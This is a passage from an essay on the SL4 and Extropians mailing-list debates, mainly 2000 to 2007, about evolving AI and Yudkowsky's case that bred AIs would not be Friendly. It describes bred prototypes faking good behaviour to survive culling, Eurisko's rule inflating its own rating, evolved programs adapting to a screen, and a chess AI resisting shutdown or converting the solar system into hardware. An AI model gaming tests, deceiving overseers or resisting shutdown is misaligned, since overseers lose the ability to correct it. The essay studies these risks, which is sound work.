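# Yudkowsky and the SL4 mailing list on the dangers of evolving an AI

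## Background and the mailing-list dispute over evolving an AI, 2000 to 2004

Evolutionary search improves computer programs by making varied copies, scoring them and copying the best scorers again. Around 2000, some programmers hoped to reach human-level artificial intelligence this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and several people who argued with him on internet mailing lists thought it was a poor and dangerous way to build such a mind. Their reasons differed, but the best known is that nobody would have chosen the goals of an AI bred this way or been able to read them in its code.

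For example, suppose a chess program's play depends on twenty numbers, such as how much to value a knight and how much to penalise an exposed king. The programmer starts with a hundred such programs, all with random numbers. Each plays fifty games against a fixed opponent, and its score is the number of games it wins. The programmer keeps the ten best and replaces each with ten copies, making a small random change (a mutation) to one or two numbers in every copy. The new hundred then play, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of generations. The number of games won is called the selection criterion, or fitness measure, because it determines which programs are copied. The twenty numbers are never scored directly. As Eugene Leitl explained to another list member in October 2000, the bits encode a behaviour, and the behaviour is scored.

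Blind evolution, of which natural selection is the standard example, works through random changes, without foresight. In directed evolution, a designer or the AI itself chooses the tests and may also choose or screen the changes. The chess example is mildly directed, since the programmer chose the test but left the changes to chance. This kind of search is often called a "genetic algorithm", and "genetic programming" is the variety that alters and recombines whole programs.

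In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky instead proposed a seed AI, an AI designed to improve itself by understanding and rewriting its own code until it was clever enough to decide what to do next. He wanted it to be a Friendly AI, his term for one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however capable it becomes. His treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) sets out a design. In July 2000 he and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which published the treatise and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

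The arguments took place on two email lists, Extropians and SL4. Extropians was the older, a general forum for futurists that Yudkowsky (1999) described at its best as very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". Yudkowsky started SL4, whose first message dates from 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how far an idea about the future goes beyond what people are used to. Most of the posts from 2000 discussed below went to Extropians, and those from 2002 to 2004 went to SL4.

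### Why breeding an AI looked promising

The plainest argument for evolving an AI was that natural selection had already produced human beings, so the method was known to work. Leitl (2000), whose main interest was molecular circuitry, made this argument on Extropians in May 2000, in reply to the announcement of another of Yudkowsky's design papers. He argued that nobody knew how to write a program that could write other programs well, except by applying evolutionary algorithms to the programs themselves. He granted that evolution writes code "in opaque fashion", but he thought the code was typically much better than a human programmer's. He pointed to circuits evolved on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture. On small problems these circuits did the job more compactly than a human design, though he admitted that the approach did not yet scale to complex tasks.

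Leitl also noted that clumsy changes to machine code make programs crash, so he wanted to evolve the mutation procedure first, inside a simulated computer, until it produced changes that did not crash programs. He called this step "really, really, really important" but did not claim that anyone had managed it.

On 24 September, J. R. Molloy (2000), the most enthusiastic advocate of breeding AI on the Extropians list, quoted the computer scientist John Koza and colleagues, who counted 24 cases in which genetic programming had produced "human-competitive" results. Fifteen involved previously patented inventions. Six of the evolved results infringed existing patents, nine matched a patented invention's function in a new way, and one improved on a patented invention. Molloy took this to mean that the seed of a greater intelligence "has been planted". Samantha Atkins (2000) answered that these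 were "simply successful genetic programming projects" and had nothing to do with the seed she was asking about. A patented device has a definite job, and a computer can score a candidate on how well it does that job. Nobody had such a score for general intelligence, let alone for goodwill.

The dispute also concerned computing power. Molloy observed on 26 September that digital generations take microseconds, while living things need days or decades. He saw no need to replay the whole history of life, and cited artificial life that the biologist Tom Ray had reportedly evolved on a 486, a cheap processor of the early 1990s. Yudkowsky had reached the opposite view two years earlier. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) was willing to run small evolving processes as components of an AI, but not to mutate the AI as a whole. Evolution needs a large breeding population, and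 he did not find it plausible that anyone could run a thousand evolving seed AIs before someone could run a single self-improving one. His objection was about the computing power required, not about danger.

### Molloy's culling proposal

Danger came up in September 2000, in an Extropians thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?" Yudkowsky argued that resentment, self-interest and an ability to detect cheats are products of human evolution, and that there is no reason to expect them in a designed mind. He wrote on 7 September that friendliness would be there "Because the programming team put it there."

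Someone who breeds an AI cannot give that answer, because no team puts the goals in. Molloy's answer, on 25 September 2000, was that AI would turn out friendly whatever route led to it, because "any unfriendly prototypes can be culled from the process". He expected AI to pass through many stages of problem-solving ability before the human level, which would give many chances to cull. Some of this was banter, as when Leitl responded to an earlier version with "derisive laughter" and Molloy replied that one could start by terminating any AI that laughed derisively. But he returned to the idea throughout the month, and it deserves an answer, since selecting for good behaviour is the obvious thing for a breeder to try.

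Leitl gave several answers. His first reply, on 6 September, opened with "Undecidedability", presumably meaning the theorem that no procedure can work out, for every possible program, what the program will eventually do. Taken alone, this argument is weak, because a breeder need not judge every possible program and can discard any that seem doubtful. But by Leitl's own account evolved code is opaque, so a breeder who discarded everything doubtful might have nothing left. His second reply made a better argument, that a useful AI will spread, and that over enough copies and enough time it will either "express its hidden malignant tendency" or mutate into something dangerous. In the first case the tests missed a fault, while in the second the tests were sound and the AI changed afterwards.

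Culling removes only the faults that tests reveal, so the central difficulty is the faults they miss. In the chess example, a number that matters only in positions the fixed opponent never reaches does not affect the score, so the search leaves its value to chance. The same is true of a disposition that an AI would show only when it had real power.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 prototypes, 100 are friendly, 1,000 are unfriendly but behave well in every test, and the rest fail at least one test. Removing every prototype that fails leaves 1,100, of which one in eleven is friendly. That is much better than the original one in a thousand, but still a bad bet. Repeating the same tests would change nothing, and breeding from the survivors would multiply both kinds. New and harder tests would help to the extent that they exposed what the old ones missed. How well culling works therefore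 depends on how rare friendliness was to begin with. On 25 September, Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky avoided evolutionary algorithms probably because he "(rightfully)" suspected that the result would not necessarily be friendly. Although Leitl considered evolution one of the few visible routes to AI, he thought the result was "extremely unlikely to be friendly".

Molloy's point about speed weakens his own argument. If a generation takes microseconds, no person can look over the prototypes, so the cull has to be automatic. Somebody must first write a test for friendliness that a machine can apply, which is much of the problem that breeding was supposed to avoid.

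Molloy had suggested using the friendliest AIs as parents of the next generation. Leitl's last objection, on 27 September, was that only the first AI to enter a loop of self-improvement matters, because it wipes out all its competitors: "Tell why that one shall remain friendly." If he was right, there would be no next generation to breed. Hal Finney, another list member, doubted this premise because he thought that a mind's complexity might grow faster than its intelligence, so that each improvement would be harder to find than the last and the process would fizzle out (Finney 2000). Only slow improvement of this kind would allow Molloy's many rounds of culling. Finney added that an AI might perhaps be made friendly in Yudkowsky's sense "while still using an evolutionary paradigm", but he did not say how. Molloy replied that it would be better to run experiments and see how such an AI evolves,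 although on Leitl's assumptions a successful experiment would itself be the catastrophe.

### The Singularity Institute's position, and Goertzel's

By the start of October, Leitl had come to want a temporary halt to this kind of AI work and was urging the Singularity Institute to reconsider, "especially if you decide to use evolutionary algorithms". Brian Atkins (2000) replied on Extropians that the Institute had "no plans at this point to make use of evolutionary programming techniques". He said Leitl should worry about other people instead, and as evidence he forwarded a message Ben Goertzel had sent to SL4 the night before, on 1 October.

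Goertzel ran Webmind Inc., a company building AI agents for the internet. When an SL4 member asked whether he feared runaway AI, he said he had no big concerns about an AI turning evil through motives of its own and worried more about evil people using AI. He argued that internet AIs would have no built-in urge to be aggressive, because they would not grow up among predators and prey and their "fitness" would lie in being as useful as possible to their human masters. He was assuming that a system selected for usefulness will come to want to be useful, an assumption Yudkowsky later attacked in his essays on natural selection.

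The same message included a much less reassuring excerpt from Goertzel's forthcoming book. Goertzel imagines a society of his agents, Webminds, programmed to be happier when those around them are happy. One selfish Webmind would have an advantage and could "make itself king". Others would notice that selfishness is an advantage, more selfish Webminds would appear, and the compassionate society would dissolve. Goertzel rules out a global authority that admits only compassionate Webminds, because nobody owns the internet. That leaves ostracism, in which the compassionate refuse to deal with the selfish. To do this, they must recognise selfishness from outside, but selfish Webminds will learn which signs the others look for and how to fake them. Some compassionate Webminds will also look selfish by accident. Greater intelligence helps both the detectors and the deceivers, and he guesses that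 the two effects roughly cancel. Goertzel was writing about AIs judging one another, but a human who breeds AIs and culls them by outward signs faces the same problem, and the prototypes that survive may be the ones that fake the signs best.

Yudkowsky's own reply to Leitl, also on 2 October, relied on observation and did not mention evolutionary algorithms. Before the final step, the programmers would have watched the AI's goals at work and seen whether it twisted their suggestions. He wanted to see friendly answers to ambiguous cases, and at least one change of philosophy or architecture that the AI made unaided and that left its Friendliness intact. These are behavioural tests too, and an AI with a hidden fault could pass them, as it could pass Molloy's. But Yudkowsky meant to check a goal that the programmers had put in on purpose, whereas Molloy's tests would have been the only source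 of friendliness, and the search could have found any way of passing them.

### SL4, 2002 to 2004

Posts by Yudkowsky on SL4 about breeding an AI are hard to find. Two from 2002 discuss evolution at length, and neither mentions danger. In April, during a debate with Goertzel, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Patterns and intelligence* that evolution is "generic" as opposed to "general", because it can be applied to any problem but makes few problems much easier. He compared Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue. They were about equally strong, though by his figures Kasparov considered 1.8 moves a second and Deep Blue 2 billion (the usual figure is nearer 200 million, which does not affect the argument). Kasparov's knowledge made chess tractable, whereas Deep Blue had to search. Yudkowsky argued that evolution makes up for its lack of such knowledge with "an unreasonable amount of computational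 power". Goertzel agreed that evolution used too many resources but still saw a kind of general intelligence in it. In September, Yudkowsky described evolution in *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* as an accidental and imperfect approximation of Bayesian reasoning, the mathematically correct way of learning from evidence.

A third exchange, in January 2004, was about whether natural selection would continue to act on superintelligent AIs. Yudkowsky listed the conditions for noticeable selection pressure, including frequent death, substantial heritable variation and many generations. Perry Metzger (2004) disputed nearly all of them, writing that slight advantages compound and that breeders have transformed animals in about a dozen generations. The dispute matters little for breeding an AI, because someone who runs an evolutionary search supplies all these conditions on purpose.

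Michael Wilson (2004) explicitly linked evolving an AI to danger in a post of 1 October 2004. Another member, Randall Randall, had written that general optimisers (programs able to pursue goals of any kind) are so difficult that "some sort of genetic algorithm will be required to produce the first one". Wilson thought such an optimiser was only moderately hard to write. He thought it was extremely hard to give it an inductive bias (the built-in assumptions that let a learner generalise from what it has seen) good enough for the AI to take off on its own. Genetic algorithms offer a way round that difficulty, he wrote, because they "trade gigaflops for programmer time and understanding" (a gigaflop is a billion arithmetic operations a second). He expected most people trying to build a general AI to write the engine and part of the bias by hand, and let directed evolution fill in the rest.

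He added that doing so would "hopelessly break any Friendliness system they have". Because computing power can substitute for understanding, cheap computing reduces how much a builder needs to understand. Randall hoped that molecular nanotechnology would come first. Wilson replied that the enormously powerful computers it would bring could let "hopeful fools messing about with GAs in their basement" destroy the world at any moment. In 1998 Yudkowsky had not bothered with evolution because it needed so much computing power. Wilson saw that requirement as a kind of protection that was weakening.

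Wilson gave no figure for how much computing power can substitute for understanding, so his argument yields no date. It also depends heavily on the claim about broken Friendliness systems, which he asserted without explaining. He probably had in mind the kind of system that Goertzel (2002) had summarised for the list in *Novamente goal system*, in which Friendliness is the top goal and the AI pursues other goals only as far as it believes they serve Friendliness. Goertzel doubted that even a carefully designed AI could maintain this structure, because a small error in its idea of Friendliness would carry over into its next rewrite of itself and could grow. Wilson needed the stronger claim that evolutionary search is particularly damaging to such a structure. Yudkowsky had argued for that claim three years before Wilson, in "Creating Friendly AI".

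## The case against evolution in "Creating Friendly AI", 2001

Yudkowsky released version 1.0 of "Creating Friendly AI" in June 2001, with about eight pages on evolution. He wrote them with some reluctance because the Singularity Institute did not plan to evolve anything, and he saw no reason to defend "the wisdom or safety of any project that does". But he thought someone might try it on a system that ought to be Friendly. He argues that evolution is a wasteful way for an AI to improve itself and, separately, that it removes the features that keep an AI safe.

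### The cost of thinking and the cost of testing

Yudkowsky described natural evolution as the procedure a designer uses, proposing a change, testing it and keeping it if it works, but with the intelligence set to zero. Mutations are random, and for evolution a future event with no immediate consequence "doesn't exist". He granted that a billion such steps can often beat a few dozen rounds of human design, but argued that the two had never been compared fairly, because no human has the patience to make a billion intelligent changes. If people did make that many, he wrote, they would "stomp any evolutionary tournament ever invented into the floor".

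This makes the difference between blind and directed evolution a matter of how much thought goes into each change. Natural selection uses none, while a seed AI could use a great deal because its chips would run about ten million times faster than human synapses. The AI would have to decide how much thought was worthwhile. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with 1,000 units of computing power, where testing a change takes 10. It could think for 990 units and test one change, or it could test ten changes with 90 units of thought each, fifty with 10 each, or a hundred with none.

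Yudkowsky does not work out which option is best, and the answer depends on how much thought improves a change. Suppose a blind change has one chance in a thousand of helping. A hundred blind changes then give the AI roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. For ten attempts to do equally well, the 90 units of thought must raise each attempt's chance of success about tenfold, to 1 per cent. A single attempt would need a chance of about 10 per cent.

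Thought is more worthwhile for larger components because they take more resources to test. Suppose 1,000 units of resources are available. If a test takes 10 units, adding 10 units of thought to each attempt cuts the number of attempts from a hundred to fifty. If a test takes 100 units, the same addition cuts it only from ten to nine. If the added thought made each change a fifth more likely to work, it would produce more successful changes to the large component but fewer to the small one.

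Natural selection works only on complete organisms. As Yudkowsky pointed out, ten different livers cannot compete inside one body. An AI could test its parts separately, and he thought blind changes would make sense only for a component about the size of a single function, such as a sorting routine. He considered directed evolution a tool for "infant AIs", which are not yet clever enough to do better.

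This is a good argument against a mature seed AI using evolution on itself. It is much weaker against Leitl, who wanted to use evolution because nobody knew how to write a program that could do the thinking. Someone without such a program has no use for the 990 units. (Recent systems in which a language model proposes the mutations do have such a program.) The argument is also only about efficiency, and an inefficient method can still be safe.

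Yudkowsky also remarked that evolved algorithms are "less modular, more organic" than human code. He was explaining why people find them impressive, and he allowed that human programmers may lose some efficiency by designing in modules. He says nothing else about opacity in these pages and does not present it as a danger. Evolution can also produce modular designs. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that networks evolved for both performance and few, short connections were significantly more modular than networks evolved for performance alone. A breeder who wants more modularity can therefore change the selection criterion.

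### What a chess tournament would select for

The safety argument depends on a goal system with Friendliness at the top, the kind Goertzel later summarised for SL4. Yudkowsky calls the top goal a supergoal, and anything the AI wants only for the sake of another goal a subgoal. In one of his examples, an action has a desirability of 14.81, and another event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action, so the event's desirability is 83 per cent of 14.81, or 12.29. If circumstances change and the action's desirability falls to 10.06, the event's falls to 8.35.

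Context sensitivity is the ability to drop a subgoal in this way when it no longer serves the goal behind it. To show what can happen without it, he describes an AI whose only supergoal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. For the person who asked, a proof was a subgoal, worth having only if somebody was alive to read it, but the AI was given that subgoal without the reason for it.

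Yudkowsky then supposed that someone copies an AI many times, mutates the copies blindly and scores them at chess. Friendliness does not affect the score, so a mutation that destroys it but saves a little computing time looks like an improvement. Because the mutations are blind, nothing screens out such mutations in advance. Ways of thinking that work only for chess replace ones that work for minds in general. He thought that even this crude procedure might produce a superintelligence, given perhaps 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, about a hundred million times his upper estimate for a human brain. He expected that the result would probably not be Friendly, but beyond that he wrote, "I don't know what it would be." He recommended the method only to people about to be consumed by self-replicating nanomachines.

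Whatever goals the AI started with would collapse into the simplest and most efficient one, "Win at chess". For example, the original AI might want to help people and believe that winning at chess would help them. A mutant that only wants to win plays just as well, without having to reason from helping people to winning. On this account, the evolved goal is much the same as the selection criterion. Yudkowsky took a different view in his later essays on natural selection.

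Yudkowsky rejected the common assumption that an evolved AI would want to survive and reproduce, as animals do. The chess AI would acquire "an instinct for preserving pawns" but none for preserving its own memory, because its opponents attack its pawns and never its memory. A desire to reproduce would also be unnecessary, because the AI is copied only if it wins and a desire to win would have the same effect. Even an AI that began with a desire to reproduce would eventually lose it. Elsewhere in the treatise, he added that a builder who wanted a particular human instinct to emerge would have to duplicate exactly the selection pressure that produced it in humans.

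*The Selfish Machine*, a much later philosophy paper, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It replies to Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection among AIs would give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. It argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. In Yudkowsky's example, the choice of test is enough to keep the survival instinct out, even if no intelligent agent directs the mutations.

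But an AI without a survival instinct may still resist being switched off. Yudkowsky himself calls survival a "convergent" subgoal, one that is useful for a wide range of supergoals. If the chess AI learned that people could switch it off, it would have a reason to stop them, because it could not win any more games once switched off. He lists converting the whole solar system into computing hardware as another convergent subgoal. An AI that cares only about chess could therefore be very dangerous.

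Experiments with microbes offer some evidence of how thoroughly selection removes what the test does not reward, though yeast has no goal system. Kvitek and Sherlock (2013), in *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*, studied three populations of yeast that had evolved for 448 generations on a steady supply of glucose. More than half of the mutations they found were in three signalling networks that adjust a cell's growth to its surroundings. Losing these responses was an advantage while the food supply was steady, but when the researchers starved eighteen of the evolved strains, all eighteen died off faster than the original yeast. This closely resembles the loss of context sensitivity that Yudkowsky predicted.

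Bacteria gave a less dramatic result. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) tested *E. coli* from twelve populations that had lived on glucose for 50,000 generations. After 20,000 generations, growth on other foods had improved in 165 cases and declined in 99. By 50,000 generations, it had improved in 119 and declined in 167, but the declines were concentrated in populations with defective DNA repair, which can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. The populations with normal repair still showed more improvements than declines.

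Together the two experiments suggest that selection quickly removes an untested feature that lowers fitness, while one that doesn't can last for a very long time. Friendliness would probably make an AI worse at chess. For instance, an AI that checks before each move whether winning would harm anyone has less time to think about the move. So Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of change in his chess tournament, but "any design features except those that are immediately used in playing chess" is too sweeping if it means that every unused feature disappears quickly.

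### What Yudkowsky conceded

A breeder who wants to keep a feature has to test for it. Keeping context sensitivity requires testing the AI in different contexts, and Yudkowsky doubted that any self-contained test could cover as many as the real world does. He concluded that blind evolution would "always eventually" erase context sensitivity, but immediately added that "blind" and "eventually" do not go together. Directed evolution is blind at first because the AI is not yet clever, but the AI should be clever enough to look for the damage by the time it has built up. If the first AI had a detailed picture of Friendliness and the tests covered a decent range of situations, any simple mutation that damaged the picture might make the AI fail at least one test.

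He was even less worried about evolving an AI's components separately. Each component would have its own score, and the builders could inspect the goal system three times or exclude it from mutation. A component that distorted messages from the goal system would show up as faulty. A complex mutation might eventually evade these safeguards, but he hoped the builders would have stopped using blind evolution by then.

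Shielding the goals had worked before in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, which wrote and rated its own rules of thumb. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. Lenat solved the problem with a small core of code that the rest of the program could not change. Yudkowsky thought that shielding the goals would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term.

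A shielded goal system also doesn't protect people from an AI's false beliefs. Yudkowsky says that a mind that wants a wet sponge, and believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire. Likewise, an AI could keep its goal of not harming people and still harm them if one of its evolved components gave it a false belief about what harms people. The breeder's tests would have to catch that error, but they might not include the situation in which it matters. Yudkowsky called component-level evolution "less unFriendly" but "still not Friendly".

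In 2004, Wilson made the much stronger claim that using directed evolution to finish a partly hand-written AI would ruin any Friendliness system. Yudkowsky's argument supports this claim for the chess tournament, where whole AIs mutate blindly and nobody tests for Friendliness, but not for every project of the kind Wilson described, since such a project might shield its goal system.

Yudkowsky conceded the most to his opponents when he supposed that AIs could surpass human intelligence only if whole AIs evolved. In his scenario, a fairly mature Friendly AI acquires a new computer with a thousand processors and makes a hundred copies of itself, each running on ten processors. The copies compete, the best twelve survive and breed, some mutants join them, and the next round begins. Each copy wants the best to win, because a more capable Friendly AI can do more good. None of them wants a mutation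 that damages Friendliness, for the same reason, so they screen the mutations themselves. Testing a whole AI already takes a lot of resources, and screening adds comparatively little.

Molloy's culling proposal relied on people judging prototypes by their behaviour, whereas these AIs could read their own code. Yudkowsky suggested that they could also keep copies of the original AI to help spot problems. He thought such a community would have "enough self-awareness to smash evolution flat". He noted that the human species still produces a genuine altruist now and then, even though humans could not read their own source code and nobody opposed what evolution was doing to them.

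### The two screens

The AIs still need to know whether their screening is good enough. Yudkowsky proposed a quick screen that uses a tenth of the available computing power and is supposed to catch every harmful mutation by itself, followed by a full screen that uses all the power. If the full screen ever catches something that the quick one missed, the AIs treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the tournament, although no harm has been done. He expected the full screen to catch about a thousand mutations that the quick one had missed before any mutation got past both. A long period without alarms would therefore be good evidence that nothing had got past both screens.

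This works well if harmful mutations differ mainly in how much computing power it takes to spot them. Yudkowsky assumed that most would be easy to spot and that harder ones would be increasingly rare. Suppose the full screen misses one in a thousand of the harmful mutations that get past the quick screen. The first one to get past the quick screen then has a 99.9 per cent chance of setting off the alarm.

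Now suppose that the two screens share a blind spot, so the full screen misses half of the harmful mutations that get past the quick one. The first such mutation then has an even chance of entering the population undetected. Extra computing power will not help if both screens rely on the same mistaken idea of what Friendliness requires. Here the same AIs run both screens, and the original AI, kept as a check, may share its descendants' blind spot.

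Software engineers sometimes make a similar assumption when they have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer, hoping that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to a University of Washington lecture slide on the work, separately written versions often contained similar errors, so extra versions may add some reliability but do not multiply it. Two screens designed by the same AI would probably have even more in common.

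Selection makes the problem worse, because a harmful mutation that passes both screens and raises an AI's score will spread. Yudkowsky recognised that such mutations were possible, but he thought it "unlikely verging on the absurd" that enough of them would build up to cause a catastrophe. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which evolving programs adapted to a screen meant to remove a class of mutations. Those programs were far simpler than the AIs Yudkowsky had in mind, and they did nothing to help the screen work. Even so, the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence of safety than he supposed, unless the builders have a separate reason to think the two screens fail in different ways.

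### The verdict

Under the heading "Evolution is Not Safe", Yudkowsky concluded that undirected evolution was unsafe and that he had no acceptable remedy. A project using directed evolution might succeed, but he expected it to be much more dangerous than one whose AI modified itself deliberately. He thought directed evolution would be extremely unsafe if used by people who did not have Friendliness in mind or who expected every mind to work like a human one. For example, a builder who believed that all altruism is selfishness could easily breed a purely selfish AI.

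Yudkowsky would have preferred to ignore projects that tried to evolve an AI, since he thought evolution was ineffective as well as unsafe. But it was popular among academics, and he feared that evolutionary projects might get ten times the money and hardware of their nearest rivals. Because evolution turns computing power into intelligence, a project with enough hardware might succeed even if its theory was poorly developed.

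Yudkowsky described an evolutionary project he thought would be reasonably safe. It would begin with an AI able to examine where its goals came from and reject any that resulted from a malfunction. The builders would evolve components, protect the goal system and screen mutations as early as possible. Their tests would distinguish Friendly behaviour from unfriendly behaviour, and the AIs would survive and reproduce only by doing well at set tasks, never by fighting one another for resources. The builders would aim for Friendliness throughout and would not try to copy human instincts such as returning favours. Yudkowsky wrote that such a project "would probably work out okay", but he felt no obligation to defend it and considered pure seed AI better.

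## What natural selection shows about goals: the writings of 2004 to 2008

In "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky worried mainly that selection would erase a goal the programmers had put into an AI. A few years later he argued that selection cannot reliably produce a chosen goal. He cited the human species as evidence and concluded more bluntly than in 2001: "Evolving Friendly AI looks impossible."

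He wrote this in 2004, in reply to a blog post by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson.

### Many drives from one criterion

In *Can friendly AI evolve?*, Jurvetson asked whether anyone could evolve an intelligence without a built-in survival instinct. One reader suggested a "karma system" that would reward selfless programs and punish selfish ones. Jurvetson replied that the most selfless human would consume nothing and soon die. A workable criterion would have to be something like "live for some time and be selfless", which reintroduces the survival instinct.

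Yudkowsky's reply, which Jurvetson posted for him, raised a problem with using any selection criterion, including karma. Natural selection has a single criterion, genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet humans have hundreds of drives, none of which matches that criterion exactly, because selection favoured whatever drives correlated with fitness in our ancestors' environment. This is goal mismatch, in which a system produced by selection pursues something other than the criterion it was selected for.

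Contraception is the standard example, and Yudkowsky developed it in November 2007 in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Robin Hanson. People have no instinctive revulsion against condoms or the pill, and sex is pleasurable whether or not it could lead to a child. A creature that cared only about fitness would have sex only to reproduce. It would eat because it believed food helps it reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they stopped helping.

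Yudkowsky argues that the drives evolved before the ability to reason about them. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No animal before humans could follow that chain of causes, but an animal whose brain finds sugar pleasant doesn't need to. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. Replacing those pleasures with one explicit goal would have required redesigning the brain all at once, but natural selection works through small changes.

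Suppose nineteen out of twenty sweet fruits in a forest are nourishing. An animal that eats whatever is sweet does almost as well as one that calculates the effect of each fruit on its descendants, and it needs a much simpler brain. Selection in the forest barely distinguishes between the two animals, even though they would behave very differently in a sweet shop.

This is in some tension with the chess tournament of 2001, where Yudkowsky expected every goal to turn into "Win at chess". He assumed that selection would find the simplest goal that wins. In humans, selection kept the goals that were easiest to reach from the brains that already existed. The starting point probably explains much of the difference, since the chess AI could already think about winning, while no ancestral brain could think about genetic fitness. An AI bred from scratch would be more like the ancestral brain.

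Yudkowsky also told Jurvetson that the problem was "intrinsic" to natural selection and directed evolution. He is less categorical in the 2007 essay, where he allows that another billion years of natural selection might turn humans into creatures that care only about fitness, as is slowly happening to the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. If that is right, the size of the mismatch depends on how long selection has acted and what material was available to it.

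I also think "impossible" is a stronger claim than the human example supports. A breeder only needs an AI to want things that are good for people, not to want the selection criterion itself. Humans don't have the goal of maximising their fitness, but they do love their children, and Yudkowsky was glad that evolution had produced "a thousand shards of desire" instead of a single obsession. The example does show that a breeder cannot infer an AI's goals from the test it passed. That makes Molloy's culling proposal look worse, because an AI that has behaved well in every test may want any of the things that coincided with good behaviour in those tests.

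### The proposed remedy, and Drexler's objection

Yudkowsky's remedy was an AI that rewrites itself by deduction, with a probability of about 100 per cent that each new version keeps the current goal. A little arithmetic suggests why he wanted near-certainty. If each rewrite had an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the goal would survive a thousand rewrites about once in 23,000 tries. If each rewrite instead had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the goal would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving all thousand.

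Jurvetson answered that he did not see how friendliness "comes out of self-modifying code", and that such code might get out of control. He was right on the first point. Deduction that preserves the current target also preserves a bad one. The remedy addresses the drift of goals over many rewrites, but the programming team still has to supply good goals at the start, as in Yudkowsky's account of 2000. Yudkowsky also gave no design for an AI that could prove such things about itself.

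Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on molecular nanotechnology, sent Jurvetson a different objection. He was responding to the talk of "us vs. them" in the original post and did not mention Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that intelligence is a property, like power or efficiency, and that nobody asks what "the efficiency" will do. He counted a system as intelligent if it finds innovative solutions to a wide range of problems, and gave human society as an example that has no single goal. Because society is made of intelligent people, he added the biosphere as a second example. It has produced molecular machinery and human bodies by mindless evolution, and seems to have no desires, "not even for self-preservation". He thought artificial intelligence could likewise be "ecological rather than unitary".

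If Drexler is right, a breeder could avoid goal mismatch by breeding things that have no goals. The evolved circuits that Leitl admired in 2000 are a better example of this than the biosphere, which is full of animals that want things, because a circuit does its job without wanting anything. On broader tasks, however, a program that plans towards its own goals may score better than one that doesn't, and a breeder who looks only at scores will then copy the planner. Drexler said that his essay "does not dismiss standard concerns", and that he was attacking only the assumption that machine intelligence must come as a single agent with a will.

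### How slow is evolution?

Yudkowsky's explanation of goal mismatch relies on natural selection being a poor designer. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, also from November 2007, he gave figures for how slow it is. Suppose carriers of a new gene average 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else, in a population of *N*. If the gene spreads at all, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach everybody. For a population of a million and an advantage of 1 per cent (*s* = 0.01), that is 2 × 13.816/0.01, or about 2,763 generations, which is about 69,000 years at 25 years per generation.

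The formula can be derived from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which starts at about 1 to *N* and has to reach about *N* to 1. It must therefore grow by a factor of about *N*². Each generation multiplies it by 1 + *s*, so this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/ln(1 + *s*) generations. When *s* is small, ln(1 + *s*) is almost the same as *s*, so the number of generations is about 2 ln(*N*)/*s*.

Most useful mutations never spread through the population, because their first few carriers may die without offspring by bad luck. A mutation with an advantage of *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading, whatever the size of the population, so an advantage of 1 per cent gives a chance of about 2 per cent.

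Most of this slowness disappears on a computer. If a variant among 1,000 programs doubles its share relative to the others in every round, *s* = 1. The approximation no longer holds, but the full formula gives 2 × 6.908/0.693, or about 20 rounds for the variant to spread through the population. The chess breeder described earlier, who replaces each of the ten best programs with ten copies, selects even more strongly. A variant that reliably finished in the top ten could go from one copy to a hundred in two rounds, if further mutations did not spoil it. A breeder can also keep a copy of the best program, so that bad luck never eliminates it.

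The lack of foresight does carry over. Yudkowsky considers a gene B that gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to organisms that also have gene A. While just 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once everyone has A, the chance rises to 10 per cent. Parts that depend on each other therefore tend to evolve one at a time, and faster hardware only shortens the wait for each. A human programmer can design a hundred such parts together in an afternoon.

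Yudkowsky does not apply any of this to AI in the essay, but a reader can use it to argue that blind evolution is an inefficient way to build a mind, or to explain why selection patched the human brain instead of redesigning it.

### Foxes, beetles and hens

A few days later, in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky wrote about biologists who had misjudged what selection would produce. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards and others believed that predators restrain their breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. They reasoned that overbreeding groups would starve and restrained groups would take over their territory. But foxes that hold back leave more rabbits for foxes that don't, and the unrestrained foxes have more cubs.

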